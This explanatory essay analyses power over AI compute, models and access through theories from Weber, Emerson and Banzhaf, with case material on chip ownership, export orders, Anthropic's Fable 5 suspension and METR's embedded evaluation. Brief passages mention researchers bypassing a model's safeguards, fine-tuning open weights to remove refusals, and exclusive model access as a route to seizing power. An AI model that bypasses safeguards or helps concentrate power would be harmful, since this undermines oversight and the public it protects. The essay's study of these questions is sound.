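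Lukes notes that people also sometimes comply because they fear a reaction that would never come. A firm might give in to a developer for fear of losing access, even though their contract forbids the developer to cut it off. The developer then has a real chance of getting its way, but only because the firm has not read the contract, and that chance may disappear once the firm talks to a lawyer. In a 2025 preface to his book, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes adds that the potential for coercion may secure compliance only if the powerful sometimes use coercion. Past exercise of power can thus maintain a capacity to secure compliance for years without further coercion.

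### Foucault and Arendt against holding power

Foucault and the political theorist Hannah Arendt reject the idea that somebody holds power and then decides whether to use it. In *The Subject and Power*, which foucault.info reproduces, Foucault describes a relationship of power as "a mode of action upon actions". To exercise power is to act in a way that structures what other people can do. Such relations run through all of society, and nobody could live in a society without them. On this view, it is pointless to look for power in an owner's hands, and more useful to look at the many small ways in which people guide one another's behaviour.

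Foucault's account is a good corrective to the vehicle fallacy. But because it restricts power to action, it would not count the case of a developer whose client gives in out of fear before hearing a threat. One could reply that the developer did act when it cut off the earlier customer, and that this action still structures what the client can do. That is true, but it leaves out whether the developer could do the same again. If the developer has since lost the right to cut anyone off, its prospects are much worse though its earlier action is unchanged, and describing that difference requires the idea of a capacity.

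In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) describes power as the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group, not an individual, and lasts only as long as the group stays together. She contrasts it with violence, which "always needs implements". A dictator with plenty of weapons may therefore lose all power when the soldiers stop obeying. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, she thought that only perfectly obedient "robot soldiers" could free rulers from depending on citizens' support.

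Arendt's definition of power is narrower than Weber's. It covers cooperation but excludes most of what a monopolist or a kidnapper can do. Her point about implements does not depend on that definition, however. A weapon helps a ruler only if somebody will use it for them, so even a well-armed ruler's capacity depends on people the ruler does not own. Arendt and Foucault give reasons to deny that power is a resource, but no reason to deny that actors hold resources.

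### Three terms

Describing these cases takes three terms. A *resource* is something an actor holds that can help it get its way, such as chips, weights, data, money or legal authority. *Capacity*, or power proper, is the chance that an actor would get its way over some matter if it tried, even against resistance. *Exercise* is an actual use of that capacity, by acting, threatening or deliberately refusing to act. Lukes gives the example of the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

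*Conversion* refers to the steps that turn a held resource into a capacity. Given Baldwin's objection, it can be discussed only in relation to a particular purpose, because the same resource may convert easily for one purpose and not at all for another. The word "possession" is best avoided because it blurs the resources an actor holds with the capacity it has, and an actor may have either without much of the other.

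The firm that has rented out its million chips holds a large resource, but the leases give it little say over what its customers train. The government agency holds legal authority, and its capacity to switch off the data centres depends on whether the courts would uphold the order and the operators would obey it. Capacity is the chance of success if an actor tries, so it does not depend on whether the agency is willing to give the order. But the firm's view of that willingness can affect its behaviour. It may comply with the agency's wishes for years without receiving an order if it thinks the agency is bold, but will probably wait for one if it thinks the agency is timid.

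## Does the largest share of compute bring the most power?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the world's strongest models while owning hardly any of the chips they use, and an owner may have signed away the right to decide what its chips do. Inferring power from these shares alone would therefore be the vehicle fallacy. The shares are still evidence about power, so the accuracy of the estimates matters.

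### Who owns the chips?

Google owns the most AI compute by a wide margin. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it has the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Almost four million of those come from TPUs, which Google designs itself. The other four hyperscalers have bought mostly from Nvidia. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling.

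No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates the number of each type by dividing chip makers' revenue by estimated prices. It then converts these counts into H100 equivalents based on the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among their buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them spends. Epoch AI splits that half using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. The analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised it to 13% for 2025, because at 11% Meta would have spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips while it was expanding in AI. Big customers also get discounts. If they make up half the market and pay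 10% less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 1.06 times as many chips as it would at the average price. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly draws them at random from plausible ranges and publishes the median result.

The method leaves gaps because Epoch AI cannot fully list the owners of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, who include dozens of smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI (2026) found in April that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips twice. An error of that size, 5% of the world total, shifts a 71% share by more than three percentage points. Epoch AI has also published a lower figure for the five companies, about two thirds. It assigns ownership informally, so it may credit a technology company with chips that the company owns jointly with investors or has pledged to its lenders.

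The Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice American rules still allowed in early 2026. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Counting the smuggled chips would raise China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 13%, which is still far below Google's.

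These shares describe the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown quickly since then. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is a tenth of what all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Some of the new TPUs will not add to Google's share, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself.

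### Who uses them?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by SpaceX) 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, so it may well have been using more than OpenAI.

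Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its own laboratory, DeepMind, may have had less available than OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Another part runs the systems that choose advertisements and recommend content. Meta is in a similar position because the algorithms behind Instagram's feed need many chips. Google could move some of this compute to DeepMind, but it would lose revenue and might have to break contracts.

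OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the compute running in the world at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were already running. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and OpenAI used 11% of them. If they take six months, only 12 million were running, and OpenAI used nearly 15%. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's running compute.

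The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how its researchers converted these figures into a number of chips. They made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services and got almost the same number, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its competitor look small.

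Virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to their cloud partners. It can also be unclear which company is using the compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Microsoft decides how those chips are used. OpenAI probably cannot move them to research, and it has received no share of the revenue from them since a renegotiation in April 2026.

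The use of compute may become much more concentrated. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year. After five years they would be using about 80% of it. Ownership may change too. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that both companies would become hyperscalers "in their own right" and run their own data centres. Tan has reason to be optimistic because Broadcom sells them chips, but it had already begun to ship a chip of OpenAI's own design.

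### Who decides what one chip does?

Several companies are involved in each TPU that Anthropic will use. Tom's Hardware reports that Google designs the chip, that Broadcom supplies it, and that most of the new data centres will be in the United States. A contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the silicon. It is less clear who will own the chip. Anthropic placed the orders, but the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance the equipment, and Epoch AI describes the ownership of what seems to be the relevant data centre as complicated.

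At least six kinds of actor can affect what such a chip does.

| Actor | What it can do | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Decide what the chip is good at, what it costs and who gets it first | Future sales, and support for chips already in use |
| Manufacturer | Decide how many chips to make, and for which designer | New supply, but not a chip that is already running |
| Owner | Run the chip, sell it or choose a tenant | A tenant's work, as far as the contract allows |
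| Host state | Tax, inspect and license the data centre | Anything in the building, if courts and operators go along |
| Renter | Choose what to train and whom to serve | Its own work, and its payments to the owner |
| User | Give tasks to a model that runs on the chip | Its own requests and payments |

The designer's influence comes from scarcity. Tan said that demand for Broadcom's AI chips exceeded what it could forecast for 2027, and a company in that position can favour some customers over others. Nvidia has invested in smaller cloud companies to keep a few giant buyers from dominating its market. If it supplied those smaller companies last, the hyperscalers' 71% would probably be higher. But Nvidia can't choose which model its chips train once they are in a data centre. A manufacturer has even less say over existing chips, though it could severely disrupt next year's plans by halting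 production.

Ownership is often divided. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. OpenAI uses the computing power and, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no stake in the campus. If Crusoe and Blue Owl fell out with Oracle, they would own the building but not the chips in it. A lender who has accepted chips as collateral gets a say over them only if the borrower stops paying, but then has a great deal.

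The host state has an advantage that no company can match, because data centres are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. Most of the biggest are in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had only three of the top 60 in July 2026. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on how states can run AI systems without depending too heavily on outsiders, treats sovereignty as operational control, meaning the ability to observe the system, make decisions about it and carry them out.

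By that standard, a state needs more than a data centre on its soil. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) likewise warns that the location of data can make a country look more autonomous than it is, since control also depends on who owns and supplies the equipment. A European government could order a data centre run by an American company to shut down, but would find it much harder to make the company install new chips or train a model in the national interest. The US government could also refuse to license the export of replacement chips.

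Counting only the owners of chips is misleading, because renters choose what the chips compute. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic, which rents it, as the user. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. Microsoft rents compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers, so several contracts may separate the owner of a chip from the people who decide what it is used to train. The people who use a model, at the end of this chain, depend on what their access allows them to do.

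Designers, manufacturers and states mostly have the power to prevent things, while owners and renters can direct what the chip does. A company with 30% of the world's chip designs and another with 30% of its rented compute therefore don't have equal power, and adding their shares would give a meaningless number.

### One vote in seventeen

Even when everyone holds the same kind of resource, shares can be a poor guide to power. Voting is a clear example because the rules set exactly what each holding can achieve. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass.

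Luxembourg held almost 6% of the votes, but it could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so the supporters' total was never 11 and Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference.

Textbooks often leave out a different rule, which *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, a decision needed 12 votes and the approval of at least four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes between them but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could supply the fourth. Its vote mattered in only that one of the 32 possible line-ups of the other five countries, so the rule gave it a little power without giving it any more votes.

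An alliance could have given Luxembourg much more power. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg worked closely together, and the same paper considers what would happen if they settled their position by majority and then cast their five votes as a bloc. Suppose each country is equally likely to vote yes or no. Luxembourg decides the bloc's position when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which happens 1/2 of the time. The bloc decides the outcome when exactly two of the three large countries vote yes, which happens 3/8 of the time. Luxembourg would therefore be decisive in 3/16 of cases, as often as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

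### A pause that needs 60% of compute

Lionel Penrose invented this measure of power in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, the American lawyer who popularised it in 1965. To calculate the Banzhaf index, one lists every group that could carry a decision and counts how often each member is decisive, meaning that the decision would fail without that member. Each member's index is its share of all these decisive cases.

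Imagine that four companies own all the world's AI compute. A has 40%, B has 35%, C has 20% and D has 5%. They have agreed that a pause on training will bind everyone if the holders of at least 60% of compute join it. The table lists every group that could reach 60% and shows what happens if the threshold rises to 61%.

| Group that joins | Share of compute | Decisive at 60% | Decisive at 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
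| A, B | 75% | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 60% | A, C | The pause fails |
| A, B, C | 95% | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 65% | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 60% | B, C, D | The pause fails |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | Nobody | A |

At a threshold of 60%, A is decisive five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their indices are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B owns almost twice as much compute as C but has no more power over the pause, because either can reach the threshold with A alone, and without A they need each other and D. If B bought another 4% of the world's compute from outside this example, the indices might not change.

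At 61%, the counts become 5, 3, 1 and 1. C and D are now equally powerful, although C still has four times as much compute. A has gained a veto, because the other three companies together own only 60%. Its count is still five, because a higher threshold makes a pause easier to block but harder to bring about. At 60%, seven groups could impose a pause, and A could defeat five of them by leaving. At 61%, only five groups could impose one, and A could defeat them all. But A has also become less able to rescue a pause that lacks support. Of the 16 possible groups, including the empty one, nine fall short at 60% and 11 fall short at 61%. In both cases, A could save five of them by joining.

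These counts translate into Dahl's measure of power, M. Suppose that B, C and D each toss a coin to decide whether to join. At the 60% threshold, the pause binds in six of the eight possible cases if A joins and in one of the eight if A stays out. M for A is 6/8 − 1/8 = 5/8. The same calculation gives 3/8 for B and for C, and 1/8 for D.

In the example so far, owners decide whether their compute joins the pause. Now suppose that A has rented half of its chips to B under contracts that let B decide what they train. A still owns 40% of the world's compute, but it controls only 20%, while B controls 55%. If the 60% threshold applies to the compute companies control, B can impose a pause together with any one of the others, and the other three can't impose one without B. The counts are now 1 for A, 7 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D, so the largest owner has no more power over the pause than the company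 with 5%.

The coin tosses are the least realistic part of the model, because companies have interests and some depend on others. If C relied on A for its chips and always followed A's lead, A could impose or prevent a pause by itself at the 60% threshold, and C's three decisive cases would give it no real power. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, defend calculations that ignore such facts against critics who consider them worthless. They also distinguish a voter's influence over the outcome from its expected share of a prize. The Banzhaf index measures influence, which suits a pause because there is no fixed prize to divide. Ignoring the companies' interests makes sense when drafting a rule that has to last, because those interests will change, but it makes much less sense when predicting whether these four companies will agree to a pause next month.

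A formal threshold may also matter less in practice than on paper. In 1974 the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told Parliament that the Council of Ministers had rarely voted formally in recent years and usually kept talking until it reached a consensus (Hansard, 1974). Luxembourg could take part in those talks whatever its voting power, and its prime minister, Pierre Werner, had helped settle the Council's worst crisis in 1966. The AI companies have no common rule with a threshold. They would first have to agree on one, give somebody the means to enforce it, and decide whether to count compute under its owner or its renter.

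They would also have to measure compute far more precisely than anyone does now. In the example, a shift of one percentage point gives A a veto and leaves C decisive in one case instead of three. Double counting Oracle's chips alone moved the hyperscalers' share by more than three percentage points.

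## What power does access to a model give?

A hospital or a government department can use a frontier model without owning any AI chips, because the developer or a cloud company runs it for them. How much power they gain from this access depends on what the model can do for them and on how easily someone else can revoke that access.

### From an account to a copy of the weights

Most users have an account, which binds them to the developer's terms of service. Because the developer runs the model, it can log their requests, decline some, replace the model overnight or close the account.

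Fine-tuning gives the customer some influence over the model itself. A hospital might supply ten thousand well-written discharge letters, and the developer would train the model a little further on them. This would make the model more useful to the hospital. But the altered weights usually stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, so the hospital can't take them to a competitor, which may weaken its bargaining position.

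Some customers, including the Pentagon with Claude, have a copy of the model installed on systems the developer doesn't run. The developer then generally can't see the customer's requests or switch the model off without the customer's permission, but it can still withhold improved versions and sue over a breach of contract. With open weights, anyone who downloads the model can run it, fine-tune it, including to stop it refusing requests, and keep it indefinitely.

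A developer's own staff can also use models that nobody outside has.

| Form of access | Who can refuse it | Who can watch the use | Who can alter the model | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online account | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Customer, within limits; developer | Developer, at once |
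| Installed copy | Developer, before delivery | Customer | Customer and developer, usually only together | Customer; developer only through the contract or the courts |
| Open weights | Nobody, after publication | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever holds a copy | Whoever runs the copy, or the owner of the chips |
| Staff use of unreleased models | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer, at once |

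Open weights are the hardest form of access to take back, followed by an installed copy. Accounts and staff access are the easiest, since a company can lock out an engineer as quickly as it can close a customer's account. But staff may be able to do the most with their access, because their models can be much stronger than anything on sale.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable customers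 and Mythos partners therefore used the same underlying model but could do different things with it.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on June 26. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

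Anthropic had changed the service in the meantime. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and customers had to accept this along with the other changes.

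Anthropic could suspend and alter the service so quickly because it ran the model itself. If it had published the weights on June 9, the government could still have given its order, but neither could have retrieved the downloaded copies.

### Power as somebody else's dependence

Losing Fable 5 for nineteen days would have annoyed some customers and ruined the plans of others. The American sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on this kind of difference. Like Weber, he treated power as power over somebody in particular, and he gave possessions such as wealth no place in his general theory. His principle was that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

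P(A over B) = D(B on A).

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A can grant or deny, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account any drawbacks of the alternative. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome. Like the chance in Weber's definition, this power exists before anyone tests it.

Emerson left open how the two influences on dependence combine. One simple way to combine them is to estimate what B would lose if A cut it off. Suppose the hospital-software firm earns $10 million a year from a product built on one developer's model, and the product would earn nothing without a model. The firm could switch to an open-weight model some months behind the frontier, but the product would then earn $8 million a year, and rewriting and retesting the software would cost $1 million. Being cut off would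 cost the firm 10 − 8 + 1 = $3 million in the first year. It would probably give in to a demand that cost it $2 million and refuse one that cost $4 million.

If a rival sold an equally good model, the loss would fall to the $1 million cost of switching. If the firm had also written its software to work with either model, cutting that cost to $100,000, the developer could demand very little. The switching cost matters most in a sudden dispute because the firm pays it only once, while the difference in quality costs the firm $2 million every year it lasts.

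Each side depends on the other, and Emerson defined A's *power advantage* as its power over B minus B's power over A. In the original example, if the developer makes half a million dollars a year from the firm, its advantage is $2.5 million. When compute is scarce and other customers are waiting, the developer loses even less by dropping the firm because it can sell them the same capacity.

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable because the stronger side tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker side a reason to change the relation. He derived four ways to restore the balance. The firm could lose interest in the product or find other suppliers. It could also make the developer want more from the relationship, for instance by offering prestige or rare medical test data, or join with the developer's other customers to bargain as one. Emerson distinguished these from *cost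 reduction*, in which the weaker side learns to mind the demands less. A firm that gets used to handing over its usage data may feel better about it, but it is still just as exposed to the developer's next demand.

A customer may depend heavily on a model without giving the developer much power, if a law or an enforceable contract prevents the developer from withdrawing it. Emerson's wording allows for this, because A has power over B only if A can deny something B wants.

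### Customers turned away and customers won back

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled from places where it does not sell its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had been getting around the existing ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic feared that such customers might serve the Chinese military and intelligence services, or use Claude's answers to train competing models, which is known as distillation.

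Refusing them could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Refusal also didn't block all access. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that some people in China reached Claude and ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and that the absence of OpenAI's products from China had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Those companies had plenty of other reasons to build models, but Emerson would have predicted this response from customers who cannot rely on a supplier.

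The restriction was an exercise of power in the sense that Anthropic could keep many of these companies out against their wishes. But it gave Anthropic no continuing power over them. Threatening to withdraw access works only on customers who still have it, and a company that has rebuilt its products around Alibaba's models has little to fear from Anthropic.

Competition can also protect the customers a developer wants to keep. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was short of compute. In July 2026 it decided to keep the model in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from the Chinese model Kimi 3. His inference about the motive is plausible, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a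 month for a subscription without the company's best model when a rival offered its own.

A lead also matters more for some tasks than for others. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, so a customer had little reason to depend on Fable 5 for that task. But Anthropic knew of no substitute for Mythos 5 on the hardest work that model could do.

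### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the powers in the table. It may forbid certain uses in the licence, but it can't see who breaks the terms. If a researcher finds a way round the model's safeguards, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. The users may value the model as much as Anthropic's customers value Claude, but they don't need the developer's permission to keep using it.

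Users of a published model may still depend on its developer for the next one. A company that has built everything on one family of open models will want the improved version, which the developer can decide to sell instead of publishing. The developer also keeps its engineers and its knowledge of how it trained the model. Publication gives up control over only one set of weights, and the freedom to withhold future ones matters more the faster models improve.

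Giving up control can serve a developer's interests. A developer that publishes a nearly good enough model may earn nothing from the hospital-software firm but still reduce a competitor's power over that firm. A state worried about foreign suppliers might want open models for the same reason, including models it did not make.

### Models that stay inside

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up. Around the same time, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal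 use only. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

Emerson's measure of B's dependence counts the alternatives that B can actually get. If one AI company keeps its best model for internal use, its customers can go to a rival, but if every leading company does so, outsiders can't buy any of the best models. The companies then choose who gets access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and a bank that wants to use one of these models to find security holes in its software before criminals do needs an invitation.

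The advantage of exclusive access may not last long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But in those months, a company's staff can use the model for AI research and so improve the next one. Exclusive access is also one of the ways people fear a small group could seize power.

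Amodei announced an experiment that restricts such use. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. He also proposed an industry-wide legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. He estimates that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are medians of very wide distributions from a forecasting model.

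The 14-day wait is voluntary, so Anthropic can shorten it at any time. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland agrees, though he expects bitter arguments over individual decisions. Such a law would give someone outside the company the power to end its staff's use of a model.

### Six guests at Anthropic

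In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six evaluators received company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

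Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. It used this right extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

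METR uses its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's judgement that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run. In Weber's terms, it has no rule over the company, because nobody there has a duty to obey it.

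In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection seems decisive against the comparison with banking, since a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority.

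On Emerson's account, METR still has some power over Anthropic, because Anthropic depends on evaluators to convince the public of its safety claims. Anthropic has alternatives, since it also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but dismissing METR after a critical report would look terrible. Anthropic still has the advantage, because METR needs it more: only Anthropic can give METR inside access to the company.

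An evaluator's influence also depends on who reads the report. The Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards could not order Anthropic to do anything either, but their findings reached a government that could, and Anthropic switched off the model for everyone. If METR reported something alarming, the outcome might likewise depend on whether an official with the legal authority to act was willing to use it.

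### Does wide access spread power?

Wide access to strong models may spread power, and open weights are the strongest example. A small company that holds its own copy of a model needs nobody's permission to use it. A government can't cut off the AI tools of a newspaper that runs an open model by pressuring one developer. Several hospitals could jointly pay for improvements to an open model and share the result.

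The usual reply is that running a model on a large scale still takes a great deal of compute, and a few companies own most of it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold the model, and a hospital would probably buy two servers with eight chips each. If those 16 chips can run 200 AI agents at once, the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run about 22 million. OpenAI could therefore run more than a hundred thousand times as many agents as the hospital with the same weights.

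Open weights do more to protect people from a developer's power than to give them comparable power of their own. With the weights and a modest number of chips, the hospital can run its 200 agents, which may be all it needs to write discharge letters and ignore a developer's threats. But if it had to compete with OpenAI in designing drugs, the difference in scale could decide the outcome.

Stead and Hobbs add that a developer might make its systems available to everyone and still collect almost all the economic benefit, because of how the market works. They also warn that a society can become dependent on AI systems as the alternatives disappear. A hospital that has dismissed its medical secretaries can't easily go back to dictation, however many people have access to the same model.

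Organisations that rent chips to run an open model do not need the developer's permission, but they do need a cloud company to accept them as a customer. This usually leaves them less dependent, because many companies rent out chips and any of them can run the same model. Having many suppliers helps much less when a government orders all of them to refuse. Somebody who wants to stop a particular group from using an open model on a large scale would have to go through the data centres, because the developer cannot cut off access.

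## What turns compute and models into control over people?

A developer has some power over customers who depend on its model, but controlling people who have never asked it for anything takes several more steps. Suppose the head of a national benefits agency rents a strong model and plenty of chips, and wants to stop payments to anyone who has joined a protest, which the law forbids.

He first needs a model that can reliably find faces in photographs of crowds and match them with the agency's records. Suppose the agency pays a million people, of whom 10,000 have protested. A system that recognises 90% of the protesters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would list 9,000 protesters and 19,800 people who had not protested. Poor photographs or a lack of competent engineers could make the list useless.

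Somebody must then carry out the order. If 2,000 caseworkers handle the payments, they can refuse to stop them, leak the plan to a newspaper or quietly lose the list. Software could stop the payments instead, but whoever has to install it may also refuse.

The threat works only because the agency has a role in institutions that people rely on. Claimants pay their rent with the agency's money, which an AI company with the same model and list could not cut off. Companies usually gain such a role by selling to agencies, banks and armies, and a legislature or procurement office can block the sale.

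Finally, resistance has to be weak or unsuccessful. The 19,800 people listed by mistake have an excellent case in court, charities may feed them in the meantime, and voters may remove the government.

The agency head's capacity is roughly the product of four probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the chance is 0.9 that the model works, 0.5 that the staff obey, 0.8 that the claimants cannot manage without the money, and 0.4 that their resistance fails. His chance of getting his way is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.14. If unlimited compute made the model perfect, the chance would rise only to 0.16. Extra compute helps him much more if it also raises one of the later probabilities, for instance by replacing the caseworkers.

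### Why a ruler needs a staff

Weber defined rule as the chance that people obey a command, and he paid close attention to those who carry commands out. In one of his examples, a Bedouin chief levies contributions from passing caravans, but he needs followers to make the travellers pay. Followers may obey out of habit, affection, material interest or ideals. Weber thought that material interest alone created an unstable bond and that even all these motives together were not reliable enough, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command.

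Weber gave self-interest more weight in *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture translated in *From Max Weber* (1946). A staff receives material rewards and social honour, and he called the fear of losing them "the final and decisive basis" of its solidarity with the ruler. The two remarks are compatible, because officials whose salaries and honours come from a ruler have good reason to be loyal while they expect the ruler to last, and to look for someone else to serve once they doubt it.

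A ruler is in a stronger position if the staff do not own the things they work with, which Weber called the means of administration. A medieval vassal brought his own equipment to war and paid for the courts in his district himself, so his lord had to share rule with him. Modern officials own neither the money they pay out nor the buildings and weapons they use, and they lose access to them if they resign. Weber compared them to factory workers, who do not own the machines.

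AI researchers partly resemble Weber's officials, since they own neither the chips nor the weights. But they take a good deal of knowledge with them when they leave, and a competitor can supply the chips.

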